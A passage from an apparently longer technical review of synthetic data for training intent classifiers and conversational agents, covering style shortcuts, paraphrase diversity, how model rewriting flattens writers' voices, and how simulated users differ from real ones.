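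Abbasiantaeb and colleagues point out that topic attributes mostly add new names and numbers, which give little information about the intent. Some topic values may even mislead a classifier, though nobody has tested this explanation. For example, "gluten-free options" fits only restaurant requests, so a small model could rely on such phrases and then fail when real users leave them out.

Style probably mattered more for the company data because real users write less uniformly than crowd workers. The company's users come from many regions and educational backgrounds, and their sentences are shorter on average but vary more in length. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also cite the company data's richer vocabulary, measured partly by the ratio of different words to total words. This is weaker evidence, because that ratio tends to fall as a dataset grows and the public training set has 16 times as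 many messages.

The results cover one task, one generator and two small classifiers, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the company data. Each figure is an average of three or five training runs, but Abbasiantaeb and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

They also generated larger datasets, with 11,017 conversations for the company and 3,000 for the public data, and filtered out messages whose intent seemed wrong. On the company data, Llama reached 76.5% accuracy, which is 90.7% of the 84.3% it reached when trained on human messages. On the public data, it reached 81.7%, or 93.4% of the 87.5% it reached with human messages. One passage in the paper attaches these shares to the wrong datasets. The shares for DistilRoBERTa were 86.4% on the company data and 89.7% on the public data.

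Llama did better with synthetic data on one measure, macro F1, an average that counts every intent equally. On the company data, it scored 0.788 after training on synthetic messages and 0.728 after training on human ones. More than half of the company's human training messages belong to a single intent, while four intents have fewer than 35 examples each. Synthetic data can supply many more examples of the rare intents. A developer might therefore want to keep the human messages for common intents and generate messages only for the rare ones.

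### Two synthetic intents among human ones

Another experiment suggests that combining synthetic messages for some intents with human messages for others can make a classifier much worse at recognizing the intents with synthetic messages. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues first trained a classifier on synthetic messages for every intent. They then kept the synthetic messages for two intents and replaced the others with the same number of human messages. The average F1 score for those two intents fell from 0.84 to 0.38, although their training messages had not changed.

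F1 combines precision, the share of messages assigned to an intent that really belong to it, with recall, the share of the intent's messages that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision had stayed at 84%, an F1 of 0.38 would mean that recall had fallen to about 25%, so the classifier would miss about three out of four users with that intent.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues conclude that the classifier used the generator's style to identify the two intents. In the mixed dataset, every message in a human style belongs to some other intent. Ruling out the two intents whenever a person wrote the message therefore works on all the training data, but it fails for every real user with one of those intents. The rule is useless when the same model wrote the messages for all the intents.

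A language model's style is easy to learn. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Short user messages offer fewer clues, but the first word or word fragment of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% by guessing. A model's style is also more uniform than that of a group of people. In *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), essays by people and by language models on the same topics were about equally varied in content, but the average stylistic distance between two model-written essays was a quarter of that between two human-written ones.

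Fake-news detection provides stronger evidence that classifiers use such a cue. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on real news written by people and fake news written by both people and ChatGPT. One detector correctly classified 81% of the real articles written by people, but only 24% of the real articles reworded by ChatGPT. After they added reworded real articles to the training data, it correctly classified 91% of them, and the share of human-written fake news it caught rose from 78% to 84%.

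Style may not be the only reason for the drop in the travel experiment. The generator worked from written definitions, while the human labels reflect how annotators applied them. When GPT-4.1 labelled the company's test messages using the definitions and one example per intent, its agreement with the human labels was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a mixed dataset, the human examples of neighbouring intents may include borderline messages that the generator would have assigned to one of the two synthetic intents. *How DDAIR you?* (Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues, 2026) also reports that language models sometimes write examples for one intent that are closer in meaning to another.

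The description of the experiment omits important details, including the dataset, the classifier, the two intents and whether the synthetic messages had style attributes. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues say that varied styles prevent the problem, but they do not report comparing mixed datasets with and without them. The experiment also cannot explain why style attributes helped when all the data were synthetic, because the generator's general style could not identify an intent there. A simpler explanation is that the keyword queries and slang made the synthetic messages more like real ones.

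A model does not necessarily use every difference between human and synthetic text. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, studied multiple-choice questions whose correct answers came from real documents and whose wrong answers came from a language model. Xin trained one model on the original questions and another on a version in which all the answers had been rewritten in the same way. The first model did not appear to rely more than the second on where an answer came from. But this was a weak test, because simple surface features barely distinguished the two kinds of answer and both models scored only slightly above chance on the original questions.

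Xin's method would still suit the travel experiment. A researcher could have one model reword the messages, both human and synthetic, for every intent and then retrain the classifier. If F1 for the two intents recovered, style was probably the main cause. If it stayed near 0.38, the cause was more likely mismatched labels or content.

### Filling only the rare intents

Some commercial tools encourage developers to add synthetic text where real examples are scarce. Amazon Lex, a service for building chatbots, has a button that generates five sample messages for an intent, and developers can edit them. According to AWS's *Use utterance generation to generate sample utterances for intent recognition*, the button works only for intents with 25 or fewer samples.

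A team could easily miss the resulting errors, because rare intents barely affect overall accuracy. If the team also used synthetic messages to test the rare intents, the scores might look excellent, because the classifier could still recognize those intents by the generator's style. The team should measure accuracy separately for each rare intent, using real test messages.

Hiring people to write only the missing messages may not solve the problem. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) compared story endings from people who wrote the whole story, people who finished an existing story, and people who wrote a deliberately incoherent ending. A simple classifier could tell the three kinds of ending apart by style without seeing the rest of the story. If writers get different instructions for rare intents, their messages could also differ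 in style from the rest of the data.

Mixing real and synthetic examples within the rare intent is safer, because the classifier can then no longer use human style to rule that intent out. Timoneda (2025) tried this in *The Synthetic Imputation Approach* with a classifier for nostalgic sentences in party manifestos. GPT-4o wrote each synthetic sentence from five real examples, with instructions to vary the content. With 75 real nostalgic sentences, the classifier's F1 for that category was 0.655. Adding 76 synthetic ones raised it to 0.829, about the same as the 0.822 it reached with 151 real sentences.

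That comparison probably makes the synthetic data look better than it is, because the test portions appear to have included synthetic sentences, which a classifier can recognise by their style. With only 50 real sentences and 101 synthetic ones, F1 rose further, to 0.851. Timoneda treats this score as inflated, because similar texts are easy to recognise in both training and testing. The same effect could hide some reliance on style in the dataset with 75 real sentences.

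Another solution is to add synthetic messages to every intent, as Su, Zhuo and colleagues did when they added reworded real news. A team can also train on synthetic and real data in separate stages. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) used photographs in which some groups, such as smiling women, were rare. If developers add synthetic pictures of smiling women, a model may learn that women smile only in synthetic pictures. Qraitem and colleagues therefore trained first on a balanced synthetic set and then on real photographs, which improved accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 20% over earlier methods. For an assistant, the second stage would need at least some real messages for every intent, or the classifier could forget any intent that had none.

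Before relying on synthetic messages for rare intents, a team can test their effect on intents that have plenty of human data. Rodrigues, Hegazy and Naeem (2025), in *From Intent Discovery to Recognition with Topic Modeling and Synthetic Data*, designed this kind of comparison for a banking app. In one training set, they replaced a random quarter of the examples with synthetic ones. In another, they replaced all the examples for a quarter of the intents. If a classifier does much worse on real queries after training on the second set, it may be using whether a message is synthetic as a cue to its intent. They found that showing the generator ten real queries for the intent made its output significantly more useful for training.

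### Setting the style first or restyling afterwards

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also tried changing the style after generation. They had a language model paraphrase real users' messages, then trained smaller models to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. One of these models, Univ, learned a general human style, while another, Exam, also received earlier messages from the same user to imitate.

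Training these models took thousands of real messages, which a product doesn't have until people start using it. Lin, Hasibi and Verberne (2024) partly solved this problem in *Generate then Refine* by training a restyling model on subjects with human data and applying it to subjects without any. This made the synthetic messages more varied and more useful for training.

In the travel experiments, setting the style during generation usually worked better than restyling the text afterward. For Llama on the company data, it gave 75.1% accuracy, while the Univ and Exam restyling models gave between 64.1% and 71.2%, depending on the version. Restyling was more accurate in only one of the four combinations of classifier and dataset, Llama on the public data, where the best version of Exam gave 79.0% and setting the style during generation gave 78.1%.

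Imitating users more closely did not reliably improve accuracy. One version of Exam matched the wording of the company's users better than the corresponding version of Univ, but led to lower accuracy with Llama (69.0% against 70.7%). A model trained on StylePTB, a public dataset of small sentence changes such as a different tense, did better than both, with 73.6%. This contradicts the paper's statement that Univ and Exam outperformed the StylePTB model.

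Restyling can also change what a message asks for. For example, shortening "Please reserve the hotel you found" to "the hotel you found?" might turn a reservation request into a question, while the training label would still be a reservation. One version of Univ changed the intent in 7.41% of cases, as judged by a language model. A filter can remove some of these errors, as it did for messages whose style was set during generation.

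If a team restyles only the examples of rare intents, a classifier may still be able to identify their origin. Sun and colleagues had another language model rephrase or translate chat models' answers, and their classifier still identified which model had written the original answer more than 90% of the time.

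## What language models change when they rephrase

A model that rewords a message also adds its own tendencies to it. This matters for template-based data because developers rely on rephrasing to supply the ways of talking that their templates lack.

### Why extra rewordings add little variety

Even a short sentence has many possible rewordings, so generating more of them looks like an easy way to add variety. But a language model learns to produce likely text and does not choose evenly among the possibilities. Suppose a rephrasing model rewords "Play Yellow Submarine in the kitchen" with these invented probabilities:

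| Rewording | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Could you play Yellow Submarine in the kitchen?" | 50% |
| "Please play Yellow Submarine in the kitchen." | 25% |
| "Can you put on Yellow Submarine in the kitchen?" | 15% |
| "I'd like to hear Yellow Submarine in the kitchen." | 8% |
| "yellow submarine, kitchen" | 2% |

If a developer asks for n rewordings, the expected number of different ones is the sum of each wording's chance of appearing at least once:

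Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the probability of wording i. Five rewordings contain 2.7 distinct wordings on average and fifty contain 4.6, so ten times as many rewordings give only 1.7 times as many distinct wordings. A real model can produce many more rare wordings, but common ones still make up most of its output.

Filtering out rephrasings that change the meaning can make rare wordings even rarer. A parser trained on full sentences often parses fragments incorrectly, so a filter that uses one might keep 95% of the full sentences but only 20% of the fragments. The share of fragments would then drop from 2% to about 0.4%.

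Rephrasing models also favour certain kinds of change. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to paraphrase test questions without specifying what to change, then sorted the results automatically. Most of the paraphrases replaced words with synonyms or made the text more formal. Fewer switched between active and passive or used dialect features. The sorting often put paraphrases in categories where they did not belong, but the result is consistent with Greenstein and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing added little or no variety to ToolACE and APIGen.

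### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

If the first rewordings look too uniform, a developer can have a model reword them again, as Kulkarni and colleagues did. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, tested how much variety this adds. They put 1,000 English sentences through 15 rounds of paraphrasing, each starting from the previous round's output. They used eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, two sizes of Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

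With every model, the sentences tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings, so each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier instead of moving further from the original. In GPT-4o-mini's rephrasings of a sentence about the United States Senate, the filibuster is "a safeguard to prevent" something in the seventh version, "a protection to stop" it in the eighth, and "a safeguard to prevent" it again in the ninth.

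Wang, Li and colleagues measured the strength of this cycle with a score:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled so that 0 means they are identical. A score of 1 would mean every version exactly repeats the one from two rounds before. Llama-3-70B had the weakest cycle, at 0.60, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. After the first round, the models mostly replaced words and phrases with synonyms.

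They then tried to break the cycle, using whole paragraphs:

- They raised GPT-4o-mini's temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. The versions differed more from one another, but the cycle remained. Raising the temperature further produced nonsense.
- They picked one of four prompts at random in each round, which did not end the cycle. A more elaborate prompt that demanded varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67.
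- They alternated among four models from three developers. The cycle remained, which suggests that different models favour similar wordings.
- They edited 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.
- They showed the model the previous version as well and asked for something different from both. This led to a cycle of three versions instead of two.

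Part of the effect comes from the procedure. In each round of the main experiment, the model wrote ten candidates, and only the most probable one was carried into the next. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Choosing the least predictable one also weakened it, but the text drifted further from its original meaning. A developer who wants less predictable rewordings therefore has to accept more errors or check them more carefully.

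The extra variety may be worth some of that effort. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort news articles by subject, adding paraphrases from five rounds to its training data. The classifier reached 83.1% accuracy without paraphrases, 83.8% with the most predictable ones and 84.4% with the least predictable ones. Differences this small could be due to chance, and a loose paraphrase is probably less likely to change a news article's subject than the exact arguments of a tool call.

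Few developers reword a sentence 15 times, but the experiment is also relevant to shorter procedures. The ten candidates in each round became more alike as the experiment went on. A model's rewordings may therefore vary less when the sentence was written by a model than when it was written by a person. If so, rewording the original seed sentence several times should add more variety than rewording each new version in turn.

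### How rewriting changes a writer's voice

A model that rewords real people's writing also shifts it in a consistent direction. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories averaging 244 words. Each model received every story with three different prompts: just rewrite it, improve it while preserving the meaning, and improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

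Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style. When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. The table gives the average change for some of them:

| Marker | Average change |
|---|---|
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |
| Word length | +9% |
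| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

Rephrasing changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying" in one story and removed "gonna" from another. These changes mostly preserved the meaning, so a filter that checks only for meaning would accept many like them.

Van Nuenen measured each change in standard deviations and averaged the size of the changes over all markers and models. The average was 1.11 when the prompt asked for the story to be improved and 1.16 when it asked for a rewrite, so removing the word "improve" made no real difference. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice lowered the average to 0.76, about a third less, but 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction as before. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length, which moved slightly the other way with GPT-5.4 and Claude.

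The instruction to preserve the voice limited what the models added more than what they removed. It cut the increase in emotional words and word length by about 55%, but the loss of function words and first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. It could also have the opposite effect, as when Claude turned a plain account of messaging a stranger online into literary prose and added the line "Maybe especially strangers."

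The rewritten stories had a richer vocabulary than the originals but were more alike. With Claude, the stories differed less from one another on 45 of 58 measures of style. A developer who checks only how many different words each text contains would miss this loss of variety between texts.

When asked to improve the story, GPT-5.4 changed it by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, Claude by 1.29 and Gemini by 1.45. Temperature again had little effect, with nearly the same pattern of changes at 0, 0.7 and 1.

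Rephrasing also changed people's language more when it was further from edited prose to begin with. Transcripts of oral histories changed most, followed by Reddit posts, while written recollections collected for research changed least. Contractions fell by 1.15 standard deviations in the transcripts, 0.53 in the Reddit posts and 0.11 in the recollections.

### Traces of a writer's background

Rewriting can also hide where a writer comes from. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to identify whether an academic abstract was written by speakers of American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. A language model then rewrote a separate set of abstracts with three prompts, ranging from light proofreading to a full revision for fluency.

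For abstracts from 2015 or earlier, rewriting lowered the classifiers' average F1 score from about 0.72 to between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the rewriting model and the classifier. Across all periods, F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.35. Random guessing would give about 0.125, so many traces of a writer's language survived.

GPT-4o removed most traces of British English when it rewrote abstracts from 2015 or earlier. One classifier recognised 56% of the British abstracts before the rewriting and 11% afterwards. The share of American abstracts it recognised rose from 70% to 77%, but it also wrongly labelled many others as American. Chinese traces survived better. The classifier missed more Chinese abstracts after the rewriting, but when it labelled one as Chinese, it was right 92% of the time, up from 84%.

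Utami and Sasano interpret the results as a pull toward American English, but the classifier also labelled too many rewritten abstracts as Korean. Each group wrote 50 of the 400 abstracts from this period, yet after the rewriting the classifier labelled roughly 114 as American and 86 as Korean. It was trained only on original abstracts, so it may have assigned unfamiliar rewritten prose to whichever group's writing was most similar. A classifier trained on rewritten abstracts might find traces of the writers' native languages that this one missed. The native languages are also estimates based on authors' names and workplaces.

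Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of personal traits in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to rewrite texts by people with known traits, then applied classifiers trained on original texts to the rewrites. Scores for predicting age group, gender, political party, personality, empathy and moral values all fell by 0.05 to 0.09. The score for age fell most, from 0.351 to 0.260, just above the random baseline of 0.244.

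The classifiers' errors followed a pattern. They more often attributed rewritten texts to older, male and Democratic authors, and less often to highly empathetic ones. The shifts toward older and Democratic authors were large, while the shift toward men was small. The gender and party results appear to come from 710 texts from the United States Congress, so they may not apply to ordinary users. Readers also may not perceive the authors as the classifiers did.

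In another experiment, the same models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. Rewriting usually reduced the variance in the texts' complexity by 21% to 50%. There were exceptions. For example, the variance rose, though not significantly, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. These models are now old, but van Nuenen's results show that newer ones also make texts more alike.

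### Does this apply to short requests?

Most of these texts are stories, abstracts and essays, so applying the findings to requests for an assistant is an inference. A keyword query such as "hotel vienna 2 people breakfast" has no first-person pronouns to lose, and a rephrasing model would probably add pronouns and function words to make it a full sentence. Some markers would then change in the opposite direction from the stories, but the result would still be tidy standard English.

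Seed sentences from templates also have no personal voice to lose. Rephrasing them probably produces the same kind of polite, complete sentence repeatedly, and rarely the fragments or spoken phrasing that some users prefer. The findings apply more directly when a developer has a model reword real users' messages, perhaps to enlarge a small sample or to make the writers harder to identify. The reworded messages would still contain the users' requests, but would show less of the variation in how users express them.

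### Asking for a particular kind of rewording

A developer can instead ask for specific changes. Chataigner and colleagues did this to test how language models respond to different phrasings of a question. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for five kinds of rewording, including African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, in which "They are walking too fast" can become "They walking too fast". People then judged 4,452 rewordings, counting one as valid only if it followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded like something a real user might write.

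| Kind of rewording | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| More formal style | 92% | 89% |
| Different prepositions | 82% | 65% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33% | 39% |

The models were most reliable when rewording text in a formal style, which fits their general preference for it. When switching between active and passive, they often changed other words too or failed to make the switch. Almost all the invalid dialect rewordings also failed to follow the instruction. In one, GPT-4o only changed "stayed" to "stay". When asked for the dialect, it changed 5% of the text on average, compared with 22% for DeepSeek, and returned one sentence in ten unchanged.

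The people who judged the rewordings had no expertise in African American English, and they often disagreed about it. A validity rate above 70% therefore does not show that speakers of the dialect would find the sentences natural.

Chataigner and colleagues also built an automatic filter, which shows how checks can remove unusual but valid wordings. The filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a sentence is, as a test of whether it sounds realistic, and rejects a rewording that is much less predictable than the original. For example, it rejected a rewording that people accepted, in which an argument that "was getting really heated" became a dispute that was "turning quite fiery". Another check, which compares the meaning of the two texts numerically, rejected a valid formal version that had replaced most of the original words.

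The filter kept 90% of the valid formal rewordings but only 76% of the valid dialect ones. For the dialect, the realism check lowered the filter's agreement with people the most. Chataigner and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo, the model used for this check, is biased against features of African American English.

Suppose a developer asks GPT-4o for 100 formal rewordings and 100 in African American English. At the rates above, about 92 of the formal rewordings and 72 of the dialect ones would be valid, and the filter would keep about 83 of those valid formal rewordings and 55 of the valid dialect ones. Dialect would make up half of the requests but only 40% of the valid examples in the dataset. The developer could correct the count by asking for more dialect rewordings, but the ones that pass the filter would still tend to be those closest to standard English.

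A more suitable check would assess meaning and style separately. The developer could require every rewording to keep the same operation and arguments, but judge how natural it sounds by comparing it with real examples of its style. This would need people who know the dialect and a way to check meaning that works for that dialect. Setting a separate threshold for each style would be an easier first step.

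### Rewriting web pages for pretraining

Developers also use rephrasing in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large collection of general text. Good web text is limited, so they have a model rewrite existing pages, often with a few fixed prompts. WRAP, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an influential early example. Fixed prompts are easy to reuse across millions of pages, but they may give all those pages a similar format and tone.

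The choice of rephrasing model seems to have little effect on how useful the text is. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes a method for rephrasing web documents on a very large scale, reports similar benefits from different families of rephrasing models. Better models did not reliably produce better training text, and increasing the rephrasing model's size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters brought only marginal gains. A developer may therefore be able to use a small, cheap model.

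Two rephrasing models can be equally useful for training and still write in different styles. The changes van Nuenen measured were more than twice as large with Gemini as with GPT-5.4. A developer who cares about how users talk should compare the style of each model's output as well as the accuracy of a model trained on it.

### When synthetic text widens coverage

Synthetic text can still cover subjects that the original data lack. Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, when they trained a model to answer spoken questions. They started with more than 10 million hours of audio from the web, mostly podcasts, interviews and talk shows. Using a 24-topic text classifier, they found that entertainment, sport, religion and social life dominated this audio.

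They then made two synthetic datasets from web pages. For Krist, they selected pages from sites rich in knowledge, had GPT-4o-mini lightly rewrite the text, and turned the result into speech in five accents. For Quest, they extracted questions from the same kind of pages and had GPT-4o write the answers. Both datasets contained much more about science, health, education and finance than the web audio did.

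Average accuracy on three tests of spoken questions was as follows:

| Training audio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web audio only | 40.7% |
| Web audio and Krist | 41.5% |
| Web audio and Quest | 47.9% |

Both synthetic datasets filled gaps in topic coverage, but the rewritten pages in Krist raised accuracy by less than a point. Quest's larger gain is probably due in large part to its question-and-answer format, which the tests also use. Wider topic coverage may have helped, but it cannot explain the difference between the two datasets.

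The new topics in Krist also came from the choice of source pages, not from the rewording. A model that keeps the meaning of a page about finance will produce another page about finance. In the terms used for template-based data, choosing new sources changes p(z), the mix of topics, while rephrasing is supposed to change only p(x | z), how the texts express them. Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that Krist does not sound like natural conversation, so it added topics but little of the way people talk about them.

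KT, a South Korean telecommunications company, took a similar approach with its own language model, which it describes in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). It used a classifier to find subjects with too little Korean text, such as applied sciences, which made up only 0.1% of the total. KT then collected reliable sources on these subjects and had language models turn the sources into textbook explanations and other formats, at several levels of difficulty. Synthetic text made up about 14% of the final training data.

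KT also rewrote some of the web pages that its quality filters had rejected. These filters discarded more than 80% of the raw Korean web text. A model identified each page's main topic and relevant paragraphs, then used them to write a cleaner version, which had to pass the same filters. KT did not rewrite text that was already synthetic, to avoid changes in meaning, factual errors and duplicates. The cycles that Wang, Li and colleagues found are another reason for this rule.

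The model's score on KMMLU, a Korean knowledge test, rose from 29.6% to 47.7% during a later stage of training that included curated Korean text and synthetic data. The increase does not show the effect of the synthetic data alone, because the model also received more training and better data of other kinds.

A wider range of subjects can also come with a narrower range of styles. KT's filters remove pages with hashtags, too many ellipses or unusual punctuation, and they favour complete, readable sentences. Some of the rejected pages were probably spam or broken text, but others may have been informal writing by ordinary people. If a model rewrites such a page as clean prose, the dataset regains the subject but not the writer's way of talking about it. KT labels its texts as formal or informal and as written or spoken, so comparing those labels before and after rewriting could show whether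 this loss occurs.

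## Simulated users in multi-turn conversations

Training an agent to ask questions and respond to the answers requires whole conversations. Developers usually generate these by having one language model play the user and another play the agent. The model playing the user then determines what users in the data say first, what they leave out and how they respond when something goes wrong.

### A goal as a template for a conversation

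*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates customer-service conversations from 28 functions for an online shop and an airline. A program links functions when one can use another's output, then follows these links at random to pick functions that make sense together. A language model writes an instruction describing what a customer wants, along with the function calls that would achieve it. If these pass several checks, another model receives the instruction and plays the customer, while GPT-4o plays the agent.

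The instruction fixes the operations and slot values for a conversation, as a filled template does for a sentence, and a model generates the wording. In a conversation, the model also controls the order in which details appear. The model playing the customer has the whole instruction in its prompt from the start, so it can easily state everything at once. A person may have only part of the request in mind and supply the rest when the agent asks.

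Suppose the goal is to put a dentist appointment in the calendar for Friday at three. A simulated user might write, "Hi! Could you please add a dentist appointment to my calendar for Friday at 3 pm?" and then thank the agent warmly. A real user might start with "dentist thurs". The agent has to ask for the time, and the user replies "3". After the agent adds the appointment, the user writes "no wait friday".

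Both conversations end with the same calendar entry, but the simulated one only trains the agent to copy details from one message into one call. In the realistic one, the agent also has to notice that the time is missing, work out that "3" means the afternoon, and move an existing appointment.

Prabhakar and colleagues gave their simulated customers personas and had them reveal details gradually, but two other steps probably made the customers easier to deal with. First, to stop the customers from drifting from their instructions, the model playing them wrote four candidate replies each time and kept the one that followed the instructions best. In a test with GPT-4o as the shop's agent, this raised the agent's average success rate from 62.8% to 67.0%. Second, a filter kept only conversations in which the agent achieved the right result, which probably removed many with vague or muddled customers.

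### People and simulators on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves customers of an airline and an online shop. In 165 tasks, 451 adults in the United States played the customers, with three people per task, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

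They measured four dimensions of behaviour: communication style, the information users give, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to errors. These are some of the differences they highlight:

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
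| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

The figure for identifiers is an extreme case from UserLM-8b, a model fine-tuned to write like a user, which did much worse than GPT-4o on this dimension. GPT-4o differed from people much more in how it talked than in how it gave out information. On a scale where 100 means the same average behaviour as people, it scored 84.4 for information and 31.5 for communication style, while groups of people compared with one another scored 97.9 and 87.4 respectively.

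The people in this study were also given the whole goal in writing, so knowing it in advance cannot be the only reason simulators say so much at once. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. Real customers, who have no instruction sheet, may differ from simulators even more.

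The evidence on error reactions is weaker. In one conversation, the agent found the wrong booking and the person just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add bags to a different trip. But the measurements count certain phrases in all messages, not only those that follow an error. One phrase is "instead", so a customer who wants the same luggage "just in red instead" might count as changing approach.

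The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its tasks were easier with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and an overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

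### Changing the prompt or the model

*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found similar limits to prompting in simulations of people searching for information through conversation. With the default prompt, simulated messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for human ones. The human messages came from the organisers of a search test collection, so they only approximate what ordinary searchers write.

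Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human and simulated messages apart. They report its AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Simulator | AUC |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
| Best prompt | 0.84 |
| Prompt with short human messages as examples | 0.94 |
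| Model fine-tuned on human messages | 0.45 |

Prompting can still improve training data, as the style attributes in the travel experiments did, but here it left the messages easy to recognise as simulated. Fine-tuning removed the differences that the classifier could detect.

The classifier judged single messages, although the paper's abstract describes this as a comparison of sessions. It therefore could not detect a simulator that words each message like a person but gives out details in an unnatural order. Three people who read whole conversations each identified the default simulator in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11, where guessing would give about 15. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that readers could not tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user, but a score of 4 is too low for guessing. The reader who scored 4 usually mistook the simulator for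 the human, so some difference must have remained.

The simulated messages also made a search system look better than it was. On 116 turns from a difficult collection, searches with the human messages scored 0.016 out of 1 for finding relevant passages and ranking them highly. Messages from the default simulator scored 0.136 higher than the human messages. A prompt for short messages reduced their length to nine words, but they still scored 0.087 higher than the human messages. The fine-tuned model's messages scored only 0.014 higher. Prompted simulators probably score higher because they repeat what the conversation has already made clear, which people leave out, and so give the search system more information. On an easier collection, none of the simulators had a detectable effect.

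### Eight dimensions of realism

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of subjects, using about 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 domains, including health, travel and job applications. The researchers summarised what each user was trying to do, and seven simulators then attempted the same tasks. The comparison covers eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, language and errors.

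The table shows three of the results. The two difference columns show how far the mix of feedback and the mix of personal details are from those in real conversations, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

| User | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
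| GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

Simulated users generally gave much more positive feedback than people did, and they revealed more about their relationships and plans. GPT-5.2 revealed even more when given a persona written for the task, such as an adult who has just learned they have diabetes. The model apparently works the facts in the persona into the conversation.

GPT-5.2 came close to people in the emotions it expressed. Without a detailed persona, it also made apparent grammar errors at a similar rate to people, whereas GPT-4o-mini's rate was less than a quarter of the human rate. UserLM was the closest match on most measures, but it had an advantage because its training data came from one of the two sources of the real conversations. Liu, Yun and colleagues also made it rewrite any message longer than 25 words, which partly explains why its messages were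 short.

Even with a realistic goal, the simulator did not always make realistic requests. When working on job applications, people mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini, as the simulated user, often asked how to improve a résumé. The simulator changed the mix of request structures as well as the wording.

### From flattering tests to gaps in training data

These three studies examine simulators used to test agents and search systems. A simulated user who is easy to deal with can make a system look better than it is. If developers use the same simulators to generate training data, the dataset will contain few fragments, complaints or half-finished requests.

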